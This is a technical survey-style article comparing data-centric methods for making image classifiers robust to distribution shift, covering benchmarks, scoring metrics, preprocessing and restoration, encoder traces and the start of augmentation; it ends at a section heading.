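# Data-centric methods for making vision models robust: preprocessing, augmentation, transfer learning and zero-shot training compared

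## What robustness means for an image classifier, and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish", "parachute" or "tumour". Current classifiers are neural networks that learn this task from labelled training images. Robustness is the degree to which a classifier stays accurate when the images it is used on differ from its training images. This difference, called a distribution shift, can arise from ordinary events, such as a hospital changing its staining protocol, ecologists moving a camera to another forest, or someone photographing a chair from above. Researchers have tried to make classifiers robust by redesigning the network, changing the training objective and working on the data. Methods of the last kind are called "data-centric".

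### One distribution for training and testing

Training means adjusting the network's weights until its average loss on the training images is small. The loss is a number that grows with the error of a prediction, so the quantity to minimise is

(1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where h is the network, xᵢ one of the n training images and yᵢ its label. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World*, a survey of data-centric methods, state the assumption behind the procedure: training and test images are independent draws from one and the same distribution. If that holds, a network that does well on a held-out test set will do about as well on future images, give or take sampling error. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is at most about one percentage point either way.

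Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a second test set for ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, which consists of web photographs in 1,000 classes. They repeated the original procedure, using photographs from the same website (Flickr), uploaded in a similar period, and crowd workers who followed the same instructions. Classifiers' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, with the best classifier falling from 83% to 72%.

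Sampling error is too small to explain the drop. Overfitting to a test set that researchers had reused for almost a decade doesn't fit the results either, because it should have hurt the newest, most heavily tuned classifiers most, and they lost slightly less than the old ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were a little harder, and they could recover nearly the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that Engstrom and colleagues later found biases in how the new set was assembled and put the drop at 3.6 points after correcting for them. The correction reweights the new images, so it too attributes most of the loss to small differences in which photographs were selected.

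A shift can also reveal which features the network learned to use. Minimising average loss favours any feature that predicts the label in the training images, even one unrelated to the object. Photographed cows tend to stand on green pasture, so a network may learn to predict "cow" mainly from the pasture, which is then a spurious feature (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*). Relying on the pasture does not lower accuracy on a test set full of cows on pasture, so the ordinary score does not show how the network will classify a cow on a beach.

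### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given image, P(Y|X), does not. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network trained on one hospital's images and applied to images from another hospital with different equipment. The stain may be pinker, but a tumour keeps the same label. The survey distinguishes covariate shift from label shift, in which the frequencies of the classes change (a screening clinic sees fewer tumours than a cancer ward), and from concept shift, in which the correct label for the same image changes. Most robustness tests for images use covariate shift, which is practical because, as long as P(Y|X) is fixed, people can check the labels of the test images, and a loss of accuracy is then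 evidence of a weakness in the network.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) writes the training distribution as a mixture Σ qₖPₖ of domains, which are groups of images with a common source or style. Pₖ is the distribution of images in domain k, and qₖ is that domain's share of the mixture. In subgroup shift, the test images come from the same domains as the training images, but the shares are different. When the test images come from domains absent from training, the problem is called domain generalisation.

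Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. Minimising the worst group's loss instead of the average loss, and stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. A comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% worst-group accuracy for the same method, with an average of 93.5%. The method improves worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy somewhat, and it requires someone to label the groups beforehand.

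Researchers also distinguish shifts by where the test images come from. A synthetic shift alters existing test images, for instance by rendering fog over a photograph of a lighthouse. A natural shift uses unmodified images, such as a new photograph of a lighthouse or a picture of an embroidered one. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and control precisely, because the experimenter sets the severity and can compare every altered image with its original. Natural shifts are closer to what a classifier encounters in use, but they tend to change camera, place and date together, which makes it hard to identify the cause of a drop in accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether progress on synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found little sign that it does in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

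An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered on purpose to make a classifier fail. The change usually stays within a small bound, say 2 of the 255 brightness steps for any pixel, so that a person sees the same lighthouse while the classifier returns "parachute". Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, contrast this with robustness to corruptions, by which they mean degradations that nobody aimed at the classifier, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. For a classifier f and a set C of corruptions, corruption robustness is an average:

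E over c in C of P(f(c(x)) = y).

Adversarial robustness is a minimum:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P(f(x + δ) = y),

where δ is the change to the pixels and b the attacker's budget. A classifier can do well on the average and terribly on the minimum, because performance in typical fog says little about the single worst direction in which to push the pixels.

### The test sets

ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million photographs, and another 50,000 form the usual test set. Most of the test sets below reuse ImageNet's classes, so anyone can run an existing ImageNet classifier on them without retraining.

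ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to the 50,000 ordinary test images. The corruptions are forms of noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression, and Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on them. ImageNetV2 is the set of 10,000 new photographs described above. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness*, holds 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including paintings, origami, tattoos, toys and video-game graphics. It deliberately collects the kinds of images that ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out, because they were asked for photos only. ImageNet-Sketch, which *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced, has 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 classes, found by searching the web for "sketch of" plus the class name. ImageNet's training set contains few such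 pictures, but training data collected from the web may contain many.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs for 200 classes, removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 ended up in the set. The full set has 7,500 unmodified images. They estimate that people classify about 90% of these correctly, while DenseNet-121, a standard network of the time, scored about 2%.

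Barbu, Mayo and colleagues controlled how the images in *ObjectNet* (2019) were taken. Crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. On the shared classes, the performance of leading networks from 2012 to 2018 dropped by 40–45% relative to other benchmarks.

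WILDS collects ten datasets from real applications, six of them made of images. Three matter most for what follows:

- Camelyon17 asks whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour, and tests on a hospital that supplied no training images.
- iWildCam asks which of 182 animal species appears in a photograph from a camera trap, and tests on new cameras.
- FMoW asks what a satellite image shows, out of 62 types of building or land use. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. A baseline network got 55.3% right in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

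### Scoring a classifier under shift

ImageNet-C comes with its own score. Let E(f, s, c) be the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares f with AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as a yardstick:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c),

with both sums running over the five severities. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE over all 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts hard corruptions such as fog on the same footing as mild ones such as brightness. Researchers usually multiply by 100, so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests ResNet-50 scored 76.7 overall, with 57 for brightness and 89 for frosted-glass blur.

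ResNet-50's better score doesn't by itself show that it is more robust, because it also makes fewer errors on clean images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. On the same scale, that clean error would be a score of 55, so ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet is smaller on corrupted images than on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version of the score, which subtracts the clean error from every term. By that version, robustness had, if anything, declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

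The trouble is general: accuracy under shift mixes robustness with plain accuracy. Taori and colleagues bring this out with two imaginary classifiers. A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% under shift. B scores 90% and 76%. By accuracy under shift, B wins by a point, and yet A lost only 5 points to the shift while B lost 14. To judge them fairly one has to know what an unremarkable classifier with 80%, or with 90%, would have scored on the shifted images. Call that baseline β. Effective robustness is whatever a classifier achieves beyond it:

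ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is ordinary accuracy and acc₂ accuracy under shift. To obtain β, Taori and colleagues fitted a line through the scores of 78 ImageNet models that had received no special treatment for robustness.

Their two classifiers are not tied to a particular shift, but the line that Recht and colleagues published for ImageNetV2 can illustrate the calculation. The predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 1.11 times the accuracy on the original test set, minus 20.2 points.

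| | Ordinary accuracy | Under shift | Drop | Baseline β | Effective robustness ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 5 | 68.6 | +6.4 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 14 | 79.7 | −3.7 |

B's baseline is an extrapolation, since no classifier used to fit that line scored above 83%. But the ranking hardly depends on it, because A has a higher ρ than B whenever β rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% ordinary accuracy, and it would unless the line were almost flat.

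Effective robustness alone can flatter a useless method. Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency between training and test performance, and they accept the consequence that a model which does badly on both still counts as robust. Taori and colleagues guard against this with a second quantity, relative robustness. If f′ is the model that results from applying a method to f, then

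τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

If a robustness method turned B into A, effective robustness (ρ) would rise by about ten points, but τ would be −1, and A would make more errors than B on both shifted and ordinary images. If a method instead turned A into B, τ would be +1 but ρ would fall. A useful method should have a positive ρ and a positive τ. Among the 2020 models, networks trained on adversarial examples averaged a ρ of +6.7 points on one set of video frames, but a τ of −8.5.

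### The line behind the baseline

The baseline β is meaningful because classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy mostly have similar accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy. They scaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out the values near 0% and 100%. On these axes, the points fall close to a straight line. Its R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for the satellite images of FMoW. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, old methods such as nearest neighbours lie on the same line as neural networks. Using a bigger network, training for longer or adding more images of the same kind moves a model along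 the line but not above it.

Miller and colleagues offer a toy model of why this happens. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let an image be a point in d dimensions, scattered with spread σ around the centre μy of its class. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and adds a step of length b in a random direction Δ. A linear classifier with weights θ has ordinary accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Substituting the shifted centre and spread, and applying Φ⁻¹, gives

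Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + b θ·Δ / (γσ‖θ‖).

In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen independently of it, so the last term shrinks like 1/√d. The remaining terms give a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The algebra also indicates that training data carrying information about Δ could lift a model off the line, and pretraining on outside data might supply that information.

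The linear trend does not always hold. On Camelyon17, networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. For CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, R² is only 0.44, though it rises to 0.93 when the noise has the same covariance as the images, much as the toy model predicts. On ImageNet-A, the line bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network whose mistakes define the set. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where the linear trend holds, the rate at which pairs of networks agree with each other follows a similar line, so accuracy under shift can be estimated without labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can turn the correlation negative, so that models that do better on ordinary images do worse under shift. Where the trend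 is weak, ρ has no firm baseline and plain accuracy under shift is the safer measure.

### Five ways to work on the data

Adhikarla and colleagues use "data-centric" for an approach that prioritizes handling data over inventing new models. Their survey includes transfer learning and zero-shot training. This is a slightly loose use of the term, but both methods change which images a network learns from.

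An image classifier's encoder turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its features, and a final layer turns the features into a class. Pretraining is training on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning continues the training on the target task. An encoder is frozen if its weights stay fixed during training on the target task. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder. Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples from the target task. The best-known model for it is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned to match web images with their captions, and it classifies a new image by comparing it with a short written description of each class.

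The five approaches are:

- Preprocessing applies the same operation, such as standardising the colours, to every image before the classifier receives it, in training and in use.
- Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of its training images, with crops, colour changes, added noise or blends of two pictures.
- Generated images come from a simulator, a style-transfer network or a generative model, and supplement or replace real training images.
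- Zero-shot models learn from web images and their captions, and go to work without labelled examples of the task.
- Transfer learning pretrains a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tunes it on the target task.

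## The case for preprocessing: making every image look like the training images

A classifier already works well on images that resemble its training images, so supporters of preprocessing change the image and leave the classifier alone. If some operation could turn a foggy photograph back into a clear one, the network would not need to tolerate fog. Let h be the classifier, x the original image, c the change that causes the shift and r the preprocessing step. The goal of restoration is r(c(x)) ≈ x. When this holds, h receives nearly the original image, and its accuracy should return to about the ordinary level.

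Standardisation has an easier goal. It applies r to every image, both in training and in use, and r only has to satisfy r(c(x)) = r(x). The altered and unaltered images must come out the same, whatever the result looks like. In pathology, for example, stain normalisation recolours every tissue slide to match a reference slide.

Exposure is a case that standardisation can handle exactly. Suppose a change of exposure turns each pixel value x into ax + b, with a > 0. If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the original image's pixels, those of the altered image are am + b and as. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

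(ax + b − am − b) / (as) = (x − m) / s,

which is also the result for the original image. A network behind this step is immune to such changes at any severity, even if its training images included none of them. It also loses all information about overall brightness, which would hurt if the task were to tell day from night.

There is also a practical argument for preprocessing. Barbato, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *A Modular System for Enhanced Robustness of Multimedia Understanding Networks*, point out that training on altered images means retraining whenever a new kind of shift appears, and that the retrained network still does only one task. A preprocessing step sits in front of the network, so engineers can add it to a model they can't retrain and use the same step for several models.

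### From the file to the network

Every classifier relies on preprocessing software that decodes the image file into red, green and blue values, resizes the picture, crops it to a square and normalises the values. Engineers often implement these steps twice, once for the training servers and once for the chip that will run the finished model, and the two versions rarely produce exactly the same values. *SysNoise* (2023) measures how much these differences hurt performance by training networks on ImageNet with one set of software and testing them on the same image files with others.

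A JPEG file stores small blocks of the picture as weights on cosine patterns, and the decoder adds up the weighted patterns to rebuild each block. Some libraries use a faster approximation of this sum, so the same file yields slightly different pixels in different programs, though a person would not notice. ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.4% with the decoder used in training and an average of 0.98 percentage points lower with the others. The error in r(c(x)) ≈ x is therefore worth checking even when it is too small to see.

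Resizing requires pixel values at positions where the original image has none. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, while bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the surrounding four. Across eleven resizing methods, ResNet-50 lost 0.75 points of accuracy on average and 1.69 at worst. MCUNet, a tiny network for microcontrollers, lost 4.0 on average and 9.3 at worst. Colour conversion also affects accuracy, because many hardware decoders store brightness separately from colour. When images were converted to that format and back, ResNet-50 lost only 0.09 points, but Swin-Base, a transformer, lost nearly one.

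Normalisation subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides the result by another. With the usual ImageNet constants, it subtracts 0.485 from a red value between 0 and 1, then divides by 0.229. Barbato and colleagues note that the constants must match those used in training. If someone skips this step, a red value of 0.485 reaches the network as 0.485 instead of 0, and the red channel spans 1 unit instead of 4.4. The constants come from the training set as a whole, so unlike the per-image version above, they don't correct for a change in exposure.

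Combining all the mismatches in *SysNoise* lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by almost 4 points, putting it below the smaller ResNet-34. That drop includes the effects of differences outside preprocessing, such as lower numerical precision. Using the same software in training and deployment avoids the part of the loss caused by preprocessing. A ResNet-50 trained with the bilinear resizer in Pillow, a common Python library, scored 76.6% when tested with that resizer and 72.2% with Pillow's nearest-neighbour one.

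When engineers can't know the target software, *SysNoise* proposes picking a resizer at random at each training step. The resulting network scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six resizers tested, but lost 0.4 points on Pillow's bilinear. This is a very specific kind of augmentation. Augmentation recipes designed for noise and weather made ResNet-50 more tolerant of unfamiliar decoders but less tolerant of unfamiliar resizers.

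### Object size and resolution

Training and test images can also differ by design. The usual ImageNet recipe trains on a random crop covering between 8% and 100% of the picture, and 54% on average, according to *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020). It tests on a central square with 87.5% of the side length, or about 77% of the area. Both crops are resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Because the test crop is usually larger, objects usually appear smaller in testing than in training.

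Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out the size of the effect. Let σ² be the share of the picture that the training region covers, K the side of the training crop in pixels, and K′ the side of the resized test picture before cropping. The same object then has apparent sizes in the ratio

size in testing / size in training = σ · K′/K.

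With the standard settings, K′/K is about 1.15 and σ ranges from 0.28 to 1, with a mean of about 0.7. An object therefore appears at roughly 0.8 times its training size on average, and at a third of it in the extreme case. Convolutional networks are built to respond predictably when an object moves across the image, but not when its size changes.

If objects are too small by a factor of 0.8, then enlarging the test crop by 1/0.8, from 224 to 280 pixels, should help. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and tested it at several sizes without any other change:

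| Test crop (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Accuracy peaks at 288 pixels, close to the prediction. Above that, a side effect outweighs the benefit of higher resolution. The network's last step before classification averages its activations over a grid of positions, 7 × 7 for a 224-pixel crop and 14 × 14 for a 448-pixel one, and changing the grid size changes the distribution of the averages. At 64 pixels the grid is 2 × 2, and the share of averages equal to zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%. The final layer was not trained on such inputs. Fine-tuning only that layer and the normalisation layer before it, at the test resolution, brought accuracy to 79.0% at 384 pixels.

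The gain over the usual procedure is 2 points, with the same training images and architecture. Training at 128 pixels and testing at 224, with the same light fine-tuning, gave 77.1%, about as good as training at full size, and used less compute. In a follow-up with the same title, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied the correction to a newer family of networks. The improvement held on the new photographs of ImageNetV2, so it does not depend on the original test set.

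### Restoring damaged images

In the examples so far, the engineers caused the shift and know its exact form. They don't cause fog or sensor noise, and preprocessing has to handle both without information about their strength.

Histogram equalisation is one of the simplest preprocessing methods. It reassigns brightness values so that dark, medium and light tones occur about equally often, which increases the contrast of a washed-out picture. The contrast-limited adaptive version, CLAHE, works on small tiles and limits the increase, so that faint grain in a plain sky does not become heavy speckle. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied CLAHE to the inputs of a trained ResNet-50 and fine-tuned the network for five passes through the processed training images. The network's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 74.5, and its clean error fell from 23.9% to 23.6%.

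The gain is real but modest, and further training may account for part of it, because the comparison network did not receive the extra five passes. For comparison, replacing ResNet-50 with ResNeXt-50, a related design with a clean error of 22.9%, lowered mCE to 68.2.

Denoising did worse than CLAHE, raising mCE to 82.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average over pixels whose surroundings look similar. They set its strength with an automatic estimate of the noise in each picture, which should have left clean pictures almost unchanged. They suspect that the filter removed fine detail even where there was no noise, and that the resulting slight blur on images with other corruptions outweighed the benefit on noisy ones. They mention no fine-tuning on denoised images, so the network may also not have been trained on smoothed pictures, a disadvantage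 the CLAHE network did not have.

The failure illustrates a general difficulty with restoration, which has to repair damaged images, r(c(x)) ≈ x, and also leave undamaged ones alone, r(x) ≈ x. Sharpening counteracts blur by exaggerating the differences between neighbouring pixels, but this also amplifies noise, which consists of such differences. Smoothing reduces noise but worsens blur, so no fixed filter can correct both. The restoration step must infer the damage, if any, from the image itself, and some undamaged images, such as close-ups of fur or gravel, look much like noisy ones.

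### Corrections learned through a classifier

Barbato and colleagues train a small network to make this inference. It takes a reduced copy of the picture and outputs 37 numbers: 25 for a 5 × 5 filter, nine for a matrix that mixes the colour channels, and three for a colour shift. A second module applies the filter and the colour change to the full-size picture. The corrections are deliberately limited to these operations because many common corruptions are roughly a colour change or a local blur, and because a module that applies the same operations across the whole picture has little scope to add hidden patterns that influence the classifier.

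The correction network learns from a classifier's loss, whereas learned denoisers usually train on pairs of clean and damaged pictures. Each corrected picture goes into a frozen ResNet-50, and the classification loss flows back through it to adjust only the correction network. A second loss term is computed on pictures corrected twice, because applying a denoiser repeatedly tends to ruin its output. The trained network adds about 2 billion operations for a full-HD picture, compared with 343 billion for ResNet-50.

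The table gives ImageNet-C accuracy for two versions of ResNet-50 from the same software library, without and with the correction. Barbato and colleagues trained the module through the newer version, then attached it unchanged to the older one.

| | Newer ResNet-50 | Older ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 43.2 → 61.2 | 38.4 → 52.5 |
| Snow | 41.2 → 51.0 | 30.7 → 40.4 |
| Contrast | 60.0 → 61.8 | 37.1 → 33.4 |
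| Fog | 59.5 → 62.1 | 43.4 → 38.4 |
| Brightness | 72.6 → 72.0 | 66.1 → 64.4 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 48.2 → 52.2 | 40.1 → 42.1 |
| Clean images | 80.7 → 80.5 | 75.7 → 75.4 |

Results on motion blur improve most, which makes sense because blur is a filter and another filter can partly undo it. Results on brightness get slightly worse in both columns. ImageNet-C changes brightness non-linearly, and a matrix plus a shift can't invert that change.

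On fog and contrast, the same corrected images helped the classifier that had guided the module's training but hurt a related one. If the module had simply restored the clear image, both should have improved. It seems to have learned partly to restore images and partly to suit one network, which weakens the case for using one preprocessing step with many models. Barbato and colleagues attribute the losses on fog to the filter changing the balance of fine and coarse detail. The average still rose for every classifier they tried, including CLIP, by 0.9 points.

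### What the encoder keeps

An encoder can also serve as preprocessing, because it converts an image to a standard form, its features. A change to the image that doesn't alter the features can't affect the classifier that takes them as input. In the notation above, the encoder f replaces r, and the aim is f(c(x)) = f(x).

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, asked whether one can control what a network relies on by filtering its training data. With labels y of +1 and −1, they call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change that an attacker could make:

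E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Such features may be faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice.

To filter out the features that adversarial examples exploit, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each training image using the encoder of a network already trained to resist such examples. They started from an unrelated picture, adjusted its pixels until the encoder's features matched those of the original image, and gave it the original's label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these rebuilt images resisted adversarial examples far better than one trained on the originals, though it was less accurate on unaltered images.

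They also ran the reverse experiment, altering each image slightly so that a standard network put it in a different class, then labelling it with that class. The resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout to a person, but networks trained on it classified ordinary test images well. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information about the label, and nothing in ordinary training discourages networks from using them. The filtering is a limited remedy because it requires a network that is already robust, and resistance to small adversarial changes does not necessarily carry over to fog or a new camera.

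Encoders in practical use retain traces of how an image was processed and which camera took it, which a supporter of preprocessing would want removed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 frozen encoders. They re-saved images with one of six JPEG settings, all of fairly high quality, and trained a linear classifier to recover the setting from the features. With the best CLIP-type encoders, accuracy was above 80%, against a chance rate of 17%, and they did as well for sharpening and resizing. Even with 95% of each photograph masked to hide its content, features from every CLIP-type encoder identified the camera's maker, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, against a chance rate of 11%.

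JPEG settings can affect classification even when the object is still recognisable. Ramos and colleagues classified images by their nearest neighbours in feature space. When all the reference images had a different JPEG setting from the test image, accuracy fell only slightly, so an ordinary robustness test would have revealed little. Accuracy changed much more when the setting correlated with the class, for instance when the wrong classes shared the test image's compression and the right class did not. The setting then acts as a spurious feature. The same pattern could arise in a medical archive where one clinic supplied most of the tumour images and another supplied most of the healthy tissue images.

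They found a similar effect with cameras after photographing 730 scenes, each once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, an encoder had to find the photograph of the same scene from the other camera. One encoder scored almost perfectly when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, but below 85% when they came from the same type as the query.

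Re-saving every file at one setting would not fully remove such traces, because web photographs have already been through unknown rounds of compression and another round doesn't erase the earlier ones. Ramos and colleagues had more success by training a CLIP-type model with random colour changes, greyscale and blur, which greatly reduced the processing traces and their influence on classification. Camera traces shrank less consistently. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, a related model trained without heavy augmentation, also retains less information about JPEG settings.

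Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far everyday edits move an image's features. They tested four versions of CLIP, from 2021, and two of DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images alone and released in 2023. For each image they produced copies at several strengths of an edit, scaled all feature vectors to length 1, and computed the radius of the smallest ball that encloses them. A radius of 0 means the edit doesn't change the features, and 1 is the worst case. For JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 with DINOv2 and 0.084 with a CLIP model of the same architecture and size. For defocus blur, it was 0.146 with DINOv2 and 0.108 with CLIP, so neither training method is better for every edit.

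Larger radii were associated with lower accuracy, roughly linearly. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 68.4% on unedited images and dropped by an average of 1.1 points under contrast changes, 3.3 under JPEG compression and 9.4 under glass blur. A linear probe on the largest DINOv2 model started from 86.6% and lost 0.2, 2.0 and 3.7 points under the same edits. On Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, simulated frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1. The two models aren't directly comparable, since the DINOv2 classifier was larger and had training labels, but both clearly lose accuracy under edits that people make every day.

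Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to bring the features of a compressed image closer to those of the original. If f is the old encoder, f′ the new one and c a random compression, they minimised

−cos(f′(x), f′(c(x))) − λ cos(f(x), f′(x)),

averaged over 20,000 unlabelled images. The first term pulls the two versions of the image together, and the second keeps the new features close to the old ones, so that existing classifiers go on working. With λ = 1 the features moved less under compression, and zero-shot accuracy on unedited images hardly changed. With λ = 0 it declined.

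### Changes that nobody knows or that nothing can reverse

Critics object that preprocessing works only if someone knows the change in advance and can reverse it. Results from the correction network of Barbato and colleagues support this objection. The network gained 4 points on ImageNet-C, but its training images contained the same types of corruption. They also tested it on VizWiz, which contains real photographs with faults such as blur, poor light and bad framing. There the same ResNet-50 gained about half a point, reaching 42.0% on the faulty pictures. A 5 × 5 filter cannot bring a badly framed object back into the picture or turn an embroidered lighthouse into a photographed one.

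Even a known change may be irreversible. Write X′ for the shifted image, Y for its label and I for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Then for any preprocessing step r,

I(Y; r(X′)) ≤ I(Y; X′).

Processing an image cannot add information about its label. In the exposure example, if the change pushes half the sky to the maximum pixel value, the clouds are lost and no standardisation can recover them. An attacker can also deliberately choose a change that preprocessing does not remove.

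Supporters can accept the inequality and argue that preprocessing doesn't have to create information if the damaged image still has enough of it in a form the classifier can't use. On motion-blurred images, for example, a small filter produced a gain of 18 points. A team can also remove the mismatch without reversing the change that caused it. Touvron and colleagues could match object sizes by enlarging the test images or by shrinking the training images. Similarly, a team that expects heavily compressed pictures can compress its training set and every incoming picture to that level. This removes detail from the good pictures, so it is worthwhile only if bad ones are common.

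The objection that preprocessing requires knowing how the images have changed is harder to answer. A learned correction doesn't need a label for the corruption, and on images with one to three corruptions at once, the module raised the newer ResNet-50's accuracy from 38.2% to 41.0%. But its designers had chosen the families those corruptions came from. The case for preprocessing is strongest for decoders, resizers and crop sizes, because engineers can look up those changes in their own code.

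## The case for augmentation: training on altered copies of each image

Augmentation trains the classifier to handle damaged images, whereas preprocessing tries to repair them first. Engineers using augmentation therefore only need to simulate the damage, and adding fog to a photograph is much easier than removing it.

Let T be a set of transformations that leave the correct label unchanged, such as small rotations. Instead of the average loss on the training images themselves, augmentation minimises

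(1/n) Σ E over t in T of L(h(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ),

where h is the network and t a transformation picked at random. The training software usually draws a new t each time an image comes up, so over 90 passes through the training set the network meets up to 90 versions of every photograph.

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write the goal of corruption robustness in the same form, but average over the corruptions a classifier encounters in use. If T matched those corruptions in kind and frequency, training with augmentation would optimize exactly this objective. Supporters don't expect such a match, but they hope a sufficiently varied T will stop the network from relying on the details that corruptions destroy.

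### Invariance, and labels that don't survive

A network that does well on this objective gives every version of an image the same label, h(t(x)) = h(x), a property called invariance. Standardisation guarantees invariance for every image by construction, while augmentation only encourages it on the training images, so the network may not be invariant on new ones.

A linear classifier with weights w and squared loss makes the effect visible. Suppose t moves the image by a random amount ε along a fixed direction d, where ε has mean zero and variance σ². Then

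E (y − w·(x + εd))² = (y − w·x)² + σ²(w·d)²,

because the cross term averages out. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is a penalty on using the direction d. If d adds the same amount to every pixel, w·d is proportional to the sum of the weights. Training then pushes that sum towards zero, and the classifier responds less to overall brightness. Some response remains if brightness predicts the label well enough to outweigh the penalty. Randomising a spurious feature during training weakens it in the same way.

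All of this assumes that the label is still correct after the image is altered. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If sixes and nines are equally common and the software turns half of them over, then half of the training images that look like a 6 have the label 9. The network minimizes its loss by predicting "50% six, 50% nine" for both shapes, so it also fails on upright digits that it could easily have told apart.

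Which transformations are safe depends on the task. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) notes that mirroring images helps with the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 but not with handwritten digits. Inverting colours suits photographed house numbers, where only the contrast between digit and background matters. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a colour change that makes a bird look like another species.

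The effect of augmentation also depends on the amount of training data. Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, lowered one network's error on house numbers from 1.5% to 1.3% when the network trained on about 600,000 images, but raised it from 13.2% to 32.5% with 1,000 images. Cubuk and colleagues don't explain the increase. One plausible reason is that a blank square can make an 8 look like a 3, and a small training set has few intact eights to correct the mistake.

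### Operations designed by hand

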